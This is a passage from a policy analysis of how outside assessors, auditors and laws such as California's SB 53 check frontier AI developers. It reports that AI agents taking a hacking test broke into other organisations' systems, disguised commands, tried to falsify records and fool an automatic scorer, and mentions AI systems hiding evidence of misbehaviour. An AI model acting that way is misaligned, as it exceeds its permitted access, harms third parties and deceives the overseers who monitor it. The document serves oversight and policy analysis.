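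There are still good arguments for using Accenture. It has far more staff than any nonprofit assessor and knows how businesses use AI in practice. It also risks its reputation if it covers up a problem. The partnership is not exclusive on either side, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Other assessors can therefore look at Anthropic, and Accenture can work for Anthropic's rivals. If METR found a serious fault in something Accenture had approved, Accenture would have to explain why it had approved it.

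Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing a company's money doesn't remove personal ties, and people who share friends and beliefs may judge each other kindly. METR's best defence is its published work. In November it said publicly that Anthropic's risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up, which an assessor protecting its friends would be unlikely to do.

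### The arrangements compared

The table applies the four questions to the main arrangements. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the assessor may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR chose its tests | The model, its written reasoning, some private information | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information |
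| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | METR as above; Redwood – | – | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only; no independent disclosure of redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | METR | – | Employee-like access | METR, subject to limited redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | – | Access comparable to an employee's | – |
| Apollo at OpenAI | – | Four agreed claims about agreed models | Relevant code, data and models; approved staff | Apollo, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and decline to confirm what staff say |
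| METR at OpenAI | METR as above | Both agree on the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Saved versions of the model, records of the run | – |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | A review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | Monitoring and fixing models in training | Models' inner workings | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |
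| US and UK government institutes | Governments | Voluntary agreements with developers | Models, sometimes before release | – |

Government institutes have the most independent funding of the outside assessors, but they still depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary, so a company that disliked their work could decline to renew its cooperation.

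The scope column shows a more general weakness, which is that in most arrangements inside OpenAI, assessors choose their methods but don't fully control what they investigate. OpenAI similarly describes its earlier outside tests as open-ended work in which teams use their own methods to study a particular capability. This freedom is valuable because an outsider may think of a test that the company didn't, but it doesn't help with problems outside the agreed area.

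### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An embedded assessor also needs employees who are willing to talk. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The dispute over OpenAI's firing of three AI safety researchers is largely about their contacts with outside assessors. Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. By his account, OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing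 of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denies leaking any and calls the firing "pretextual". Wang warned that staff would now be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

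OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. This allegedly included sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)). On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it encouraged its safety researchers to work with outside groups (ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026)).

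The public can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the former employees deny the main accusation. Both sides could be partly right, since someone whose job is to give information to an assessor may honestly think that sharing a document is part of that job while the company disagrees. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to act if the three broke clear rules, but vague rules would have allowed it to punish unwelcome openness as a rule violation.

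Korbak and Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, though for less than METR had proposed.

The effect on other employees may last longer. Staff can conclude that talking to an assessor is risky without knowing whether the three did anything wrong. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell assessors. Without such rules, cautious employees will say as little as possible, and assessors may take their silence to mean there is no problem.

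### Small teams with borrowed computing power

The assessors are far smaller than the companies they assess. Apollo's team of six will have 24 person-months at OpenAI, or six person-months for each of its four claims if the time is divided equally. The Hugging Face investigation had at most 18 person-days.

Governments have more money than the nonprofits but still little by the industry's standards. Anthropic expects to put at least $1 billion into evaluation over five years, or $200 million a year. That is 20 times the annual allocation of the US government's centre and about two and a half times AISI's budget. The money is for building capacity in this field, so Accenture's team inside Anthropic may receive only part of it.

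Developers can also afford to buy an assessor. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. At its current allocation, the US centre would take 500 years to receive that much. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, and Mowshowitz reads it that way. But an assessor may have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might want to buy it.

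Even METR relies on developers for some of the computing it needs to test frontier models, which they supply free. In 2026, a thief used one of METR's access keys for three weeks, consuming credits that would have cost about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR struggled to tell the theft from its researchers' normal work because they use models so heavily.

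Free credits give developers some power over what METR can afford to test, although they differ from a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them. If a company stopped providing credits, it might prevent a report without having to censor it, because METR might no longer be able to do the work.

### Which restrictions protect secrets?

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders can take away. They fear that an assessor's staff could carry valuable information to rivals, and criminals have already targeted METR. METR discovered that it had accidentally loaded sensitive model data into a database that attackers had probed through a public website. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably ask for better precautions after the incident.

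A useful test of a restriction is whether the assessor can still publicly report a bad finding without revealing the secret behind it. During the July pilot, OpenAI accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site and gave them company computers that never left the premises. These rules pass the test because, although they make the work less convenient and prevent people from copying code, an assessor can still announce that the monitoring is poor.

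Redactions are harder to judge. If an assessor finds that a monitoring system misses a third of dangerous actions because of a flaw, the company has good reason to remove the description of the flaw until it has fixed it, and perhaps longer, but much less reason to remove the miss rate. If it removes both and forbids the assessor to mention the redactions, readers may think the system works. Apollo's agreement reduces this danger because Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

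A right to withhold evidence from the assessor is more dangerous than a right to remove it from a report, because an assessor that has seen the evidence can at least object to its removal. If the evidence is withheld, the assessor can't tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or hiding something embarrassing, and the same training record could be both. OpenAI's promise not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable is therefore hard for Apollo to check.

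Some limits on which OpenAI staff an assessor can contact make sense, since interviews take up employees' time and not everyone needs to discuss the company's most valuable techniques. But if a confidentiality agreement already stops the assessor from publishing secrets, a list of approved contacts adds only a little protection, and it gives OpenAI a say in which version of events the assessor hears. The rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI when anyone else gets in touch is worse in this respect, because people with the most serious complaints may be the least willing to let the company know they are complaining.

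The attestation rule is better justified, because employees can be wrong and a report shouldn't present their unverified claims as fact. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks, and Apollo can't find records to settle it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, the rule lets Apollo report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Readers will know that something is missing, but not whether it is serious.

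A limited scope can keep a problem out of a report even when the assessor publishes everything it finds. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a sensible place to start because that run may produce the most capable model. But if a smaller run produced a model that deceived its monitors, METR could follow every rule and still miss it.

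## What do the laws require, and what do they leave to the companies?

California requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. Only Illinois will require them to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The companies write the frameworks themselves, and all three states define a reportable incident so narrowly that even the Hugging Face breach may not count. The European Union has stronger powers to inspect models and impose fines.

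### The laws compared

The California Legislature passed the first of the state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, including those for later adjustments. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

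Only a handful of models are that large, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law firm adds that a developer falls under one of these states' laws if people in that state can use its models, even if it has no office there.

Two other California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate auditors instead of developers. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work.

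The EU's AI Act covers smaller models than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way for developers to comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
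|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Auditors of AI systems | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| **What developers must publish** | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Nothing | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed |
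| **Reportable incidents** | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, some deception of the developer | None | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| **Outside audit** | No | Not required | No | Every year | No annual audit; outside evaluations under the Code, with exceptions |
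| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | Removal from the register, then referral | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
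| **Start** | January 2026 | Auditors must register by January 2029 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The American fines are small. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. If a developer has a one in ten chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for a single violation in California is at most $100,000, which is unlikely to outweigh the benefit of an earlier launch. The attorney general could count several violations in one case. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones, according to the full text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

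### Publishing, following and checking

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the law requires the company to publish the framework, the public can read this promise, and if the law requires the company to follow it, skipping the test is illegal. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it ran the test unless the law also requires it to let someone check its records.

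| Law | Publish a framework | Follow it | Let someone check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes, an annual auditor |
| EU AI Act and Code | In summary, where needed | Yes, for companies that sign the Code | Yes, the Commission |

The duty to follow the framework is an advance on the voluntary commitments, because a company that breaks its own safety framework can now be fined. But SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the framework. A company must describe its approach to ten subjects, such as how it defines dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal deployment, but it decides what level of danger is acceptable.

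The company can also change its policy. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. The law requires a developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but no one has to approve it. Read literally, the law would let a company drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new policy on 31 March. The company would still have to publish an honest summary of its risk assessments by the release date.

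Illinois adds an audit requirement. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The company must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The auditor's report must cover any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

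The audit covers the company's duties concerning its framework, its published reports and the truth of its statements. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The state also receives only the redacted report. An auditor could honestly find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

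Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's result. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Accenture might be able to audit Anthropic if the term means only shares, but probably not if it also includes the business Accenture gets from Anthropic's products.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 set rules for AI auditors but do not require companies to hire them, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Under AB 1405, auditors who assess compliance with state law must register, avoid interests that could impair their objectivity, and not review their own earlier work. SB 813 creates a voluntary government credential for organisations that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. If someone sues a developer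 over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, which gives companies some reason to commission one.

The European Commission can investigate a model without the company's invitation. It can demand documents, test the model through a technical connection, appoint independent experts to do so, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. These are the strongest powers in any of the laws. The Code also commits its signatories to use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can show that it does in another way.

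### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers four kinds of incident. It would cover little of the breach, even if all the models involved were large enough to count as frontier models.

| Kind of incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or dies | No known injuries |
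| A catastrophic risk comes true: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No sign of harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or dies | OpenAI lost control, but there were no known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

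There is a reasonable case that the breach qualified under the rule on deception. The rule excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. METR found that some agents disguised commands and looked for ways to falsify records they believed OpenAI would check, and the agents also attacked another company.

OpenAI could reply that the disguised commands were small experiments and easy to spot, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is separate from the company's monitoring. SB 53 also does not specify when a catastrophic risk has "materially increased". A cautious company would have filed a report, but OpenAI would have a reasonable defence if it did not.

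If the breach qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to file a report. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, which makes the deadline 4 August. It might argue that it discovered the deception only through METR's investigation. If the 15 days ran from 26 August, when METR published its findings, the deadline would be 10 September. The 24-hour rule would not apply, because nobody's life was in imminent danger.

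New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours. If their laws had been in force and OpenAI had known enough on 20 July to trigger the deadline, it would have had to report by 23 July. But both laws copy California's definition almost word for word, and the shorter deadline doesn't help if a company can argue under that definition that it has nothing to report.

The EU's Code fits this kind of event better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, even if no one is hurt. But OpenAI could question whether the rules covered the internal research model behind most of the attack, since the Act is about models on the European market.

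SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim of an incident about it. OpenAI's four-week delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach probably didn't violate the law's incident rules, because the breach caused no known injuries or catastrophic damage. Members of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but only if they know about it.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public can't easily learn whether OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face. The exemption is defensible, since a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from checking whether companies are reporting what they should.

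### The first year of SB 53

So far, the visible results of SB 53 are mostly documents. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Developers also send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal deployment, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York allows a different schedule only if the regulator agrees.

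The public sees neither these summaries nor the individual incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. This will show something about how often companies report incidents, but may not show which companies had problems.

The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) in November, a little over a year after SB 53 became law. The paper argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws. It relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check the companies' claims.

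Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but want California to build more capacity to evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat some basic questions as ones California still has to settle, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

The report's description of the law is slightly generous. SB 53 lets officials receive and review reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it gives no one the power to enter a company, test a model or inspect the records behind a framework. The "trust" part is therefore much better developed than the "verify" part. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, and Dean Ball, an adviser, have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, two of the companies it concerns. Others who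 worked on it are now at assessors or AI policy organisations.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this weakness soon after the law passed, arguing that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The prediction has proved partly correct, as the best-known incidents became known through victims, companies' own searches and a lawsuit brought under other laws.

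Before SB 53, its author, California state senator Scott Wiener, proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which included outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final version, a state department only recommends changes to the legislature. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audits might return under the next governor, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported.

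Newsom moved sooner, publishing recommendations on 18 November that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, to standards set by the state. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would also widen incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. His September order had asked experts to consider making companies report loss-of-control events, a requirement that would close the gap exposed by the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers would still have to turn these proposals into law.

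### Employees who report risks

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored its framework, so protecting them matters most where no one else can check. SB 53 prohibits a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem.

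If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who can't see the company's internal discussions. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee monthly updates and share the reports with its directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with a director accused in it.

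SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. SB 53's protection also doesn't cover reports to outside assessors or journalists.

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why that second limit matters. OpenAI accuses them of sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation. Their warnings to managers could qualify for protection if they concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. But even if everything the researchers say is true, SB 53 would not specifically protect a conversation with an outside assessor such as METR. A law that relies on outside assessors could reasonably add them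 to the list of protected recipients, at least when the company has already given them access to confidential information.

Illinois has nearly the same protections, and it also changed its general whistleblower law to cover good-faith reports of violations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there depend on other laws. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive applies to violations of the AI Act.

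### Washington against the states

Congress has passed no comparable law. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, so it imposes no duties. The federal testing programme that President Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can investigate AI companies under existing law. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents, so it may obtain evidence that SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose. But an inquiry is limited to particular suspicions and then ends, so it can't replace regular checks.

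The Trump administration has also tried to discourage the states from acting. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that threatens states with Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding over their AI laws, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. But an executive order cannot overturn a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

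Despite the order, New York adopted the final version of its law in March 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315 in May. The Illinois bill passed with support from both parties, 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the state can let companies follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of its own. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but the federal rules must require an independent audit at least as strict as its own. If Congress passed a law that required only transparency, Illinois would still require companies to have an audit unless Congress expressly overrode the state's law.

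### Objections to the laws

Some opponents worry about cost. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government fears that overregulation will discourage AI development. The revenue threshold in the laws partly addresses this concern. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that needed one 1% of its revenue. The leading companies already did much of the other work voluntarily, such as writing a framework and a system card, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. The cost objection may become stronger as more companies cross the threshold, particularly those with high revenue from other products and only one large model.

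Companies also complain that the rules differ from state to state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork". Reporting deadlines do differ, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls the New York law another unique state standard.

But the state laws are fairly uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that all three states use the same core template. The frameworks and model reports required in New York and California are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, which is very nearly right, though New York requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail". A company that already complies in California would mainly have to report incidents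 within 72 hours, commission the Illinois audit, and, in both New York and Illinois, file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The bigger drawback of this uniformity is that New York and Illinois also copied California's weak definition of an incident.

The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. TechNet, an industry group, complained that Illinois would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The law's text partly supports this complaint, because it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and none exist yet for frontier AI.

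Defenders of the laws can reply that there is still time to write standards for auditors. California must publish its criteria for credentialed auditors by May 2027, eight months before the Illinois audits begin. Illinois also requires auditors to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, so an ordinary accounting firm would have to bring in specialists.

Regulators may also lack expertise in AI. In California and Illinois, the reports are handled by emergency management agencies, which are not an obvious place to find it. New York instead created a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services and gave it the power to make rules. Large developers must cover that office's costs, and Illinois will charge them fees as well. The money should help pay for specialists, but they will still be hard to hire because AI companies are competing for the same people.

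According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), private auditors reduce the number of experts a state needs, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, points out that their contracts with developers can create a conflict of interest. In Illinois, the developer picks the auditor each year, and the law doesn't stop it from replacing one whose last report it disliked.

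## What would adequate independent checking require?

Adequate checking would need assessors who can examine a company's internal models, records and staff for months at a time, who lose nothing by reporting bad news, and whose own work is also inspected. No frontier developer has yet been checked this way. The most detailed plan for such checking is still the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

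### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure confidence in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. In principle, an audit at the highest level could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible. Greater access reduces how much an auditor has to take on trust.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
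|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | A few weeks to a few months | Months, at least | Several years | Continuous |
| **Access to models** | Several versions through a technical connection, with filters on or off | Some inner workings, samples of training and test logs | All models, training data and detailed logs | The same, with records that reveal tampering |
| **Access to the organisation** | Written statements, interviews with key staff | Internal safety documents, past incidents, decision records, staff from several departments | Any system, decision or relevant employee | Several separate audit teams, inspections at short notice |
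| **What the auditor still assumes** | The company's statements are true | The samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |
| **Estimated cost** | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
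| **Feasible (as judged in January 2026)** | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one in use, which can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. AAL-3 should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the company did not mention. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a rich and determined cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms treaty, and think it may one day be needed for an agreement between the United States and China.

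They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers because assessors can already do it and it is better than relying on the company alone, although some professions would not call it an audit. They want the companies closest to the lead to reach AAL-2 soon, since the newest models are the least understood and AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. One possible definition of that group is any company that, within the past year, has produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

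These recommendations are based on what is achievable and don't imply that AAL-2 is enough. According to the paper, an AAL-2 audit can miss secret training runs, sophisticated fraud and problems in any area the auditor did not sample.

The main obstacle to going further is technology rather than cost. Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible because much of the technology was not ready. An auditor would need a reliable way to account for all use of a company's chips, and cryptographic records of how the company trained each model. For AAL-4, the auditor would also have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips. The 2027 estimates assumed that large investments in these tools would begin soon.

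AAL-3 also depends on institutions that do not exist. Someone other than the developer would have to pay the auditors, and an oversight body would have to receive their full reports and be able to inspect the audit itself.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that it has reported every serious incident caused by the models it uses internally. The auditor first has to settle what "serious" means. Under California's narrow definition, a company might truthfully claim this even if it hadn't reported that its AI agents had broken into a hospital's network without hurting anyone. A better definition would include any unauthorised access to someone else's system and specify whom the company should have told.

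At AAL-1, the company would sign a statement that it knew of no such incident. The auditor could test the models it was given and read the company's procedure for reporting incidents, but might not know which other models staff were using. It could conclude only that nothing it saw contradicted the statement. The statement could also be sincere but wrong. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI could honestly have denied that its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, because it had not yet discovered the breach.

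An AAL-2 auditor would see records of past incidents, samples of logs and staff from several departments. The result would depend on how the auditor chose the samples. Imagine that a monitoring system raised 400 serious alerts in a year and staff dismissed all of them, two of them wrongly. If the auditor rechecks 100 at random, the chance that both mistakes are among the other 300 is

(300/400) × (299/399) ≈ 56%

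The auditor therefore has a 44% chance of finding at least one of them. Rechecking all 400 would greatly improve the odds and is probably affordable. Picking ordinary work sessions at random would be much worse, because if an incident left traces in 20 of a million sessions, a sample of 5,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Access to alerts might have been enough for an auditor to raise concerns at OpenAI, even though alerts show only what the monitoring system detected. OpenAI's staff had received alerts in June and early July about agents misusing internal servers. An auditor with access to those records could have asked, before the attack on Hugging Face, why the hacking tests were continuing.

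At AAL-3, the auditor could search all the logs with its own tools, interview anyone relevant and read internal messages about safety. It could also compare the logs with the company's use of computing power. If the logs explained only 96% of that use, the auditor would ask about the other 4%. These checks still depend on the logs being accurate. An October post listed in METR's *Updates* warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urges companies to treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security.

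AAL-4 addresses that problem with records that reveal tampering, several audit teams independent of one another, and rewards for employees who expose hidden uses of computing power. The auditor could then say that the records were complete and genuine and contained no sign of a serious unreported incident. This would not quite prove that no such incident had occurred, because one might leave traces that nobody recognised.

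### Models that change faster than audits

An audit that takes months may describe a model the company has already replaced. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and METR published its evaluation of Opus 5.5 three weeks later. An AAL-2 audit begun that day in early September would still have been under way when the next model was released.

Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things on different schedules. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an incident would prompt a separate review, and automated tools would track day-to-day changes in model behaviour. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding held, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. For example, a favourable finding on a company's monitoring would expire if the company gave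 its agents access to systems that the monitoring did not cover.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly concludes that, for misalignment risk, assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale. This answers much of the objection, because a company's practices usually change more slowly than its models. Periodic assessment helps little if a new model behaves in a way that none of the automated tools can detect.

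### What METR wants developers to answer

In October 2026, METR proposed a way for developers to work with it on producing and publishing evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. Its questions cover three subjects:

- **Misalignment.** What do a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and could training be suppressing evidence of something worse?
- **Control.** Could the agents a company uses internally do serious harm without anyone catching them?
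- **AI research.** How much is automation speeding up the growth of the company's AI capabilities?

An assessor needs to know how the developer trained a model as well as how often the model now misbehaves. A model that is penalised whenever a monitor catches it cheating might stop cheating or might only become harder to catch, and the number of alerts would fall in both cases.

METR has asked for much the same kind of access to investigate individual incidents. Tom's Guide reports that it wants to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Answering the question about control would also require knowing what each agent can access and which of its actions the company monitors. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR relied on figures for unreleased models and computing power to measure acceleration.

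Testing the finished product would answer none of these questions. The one about AI research is also urgent. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that experts disagreed about how likely extreme acceleration was, but considered it possible and thought it justified preparing now.

METR has some stake in its proposal because it would do the assessing. But it takes no payment for this work, and another qualified assessor could ask the same questions.

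### Secrets and false reassurance

Companies worry that such deep access could expose their secrets, and an assessor who works with several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. METR's staff embedded at Anthropic generally can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or the design of the models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They also work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

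Outside AI, companies considering a merger often manage similar risks by letting a small "clean team" examine confidential information that neither company's managers may see. Software might eventually let an assessor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

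If a company still refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, counting the refusal against the company as financial auditors do. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise improve its report by withholding the worst evidence.

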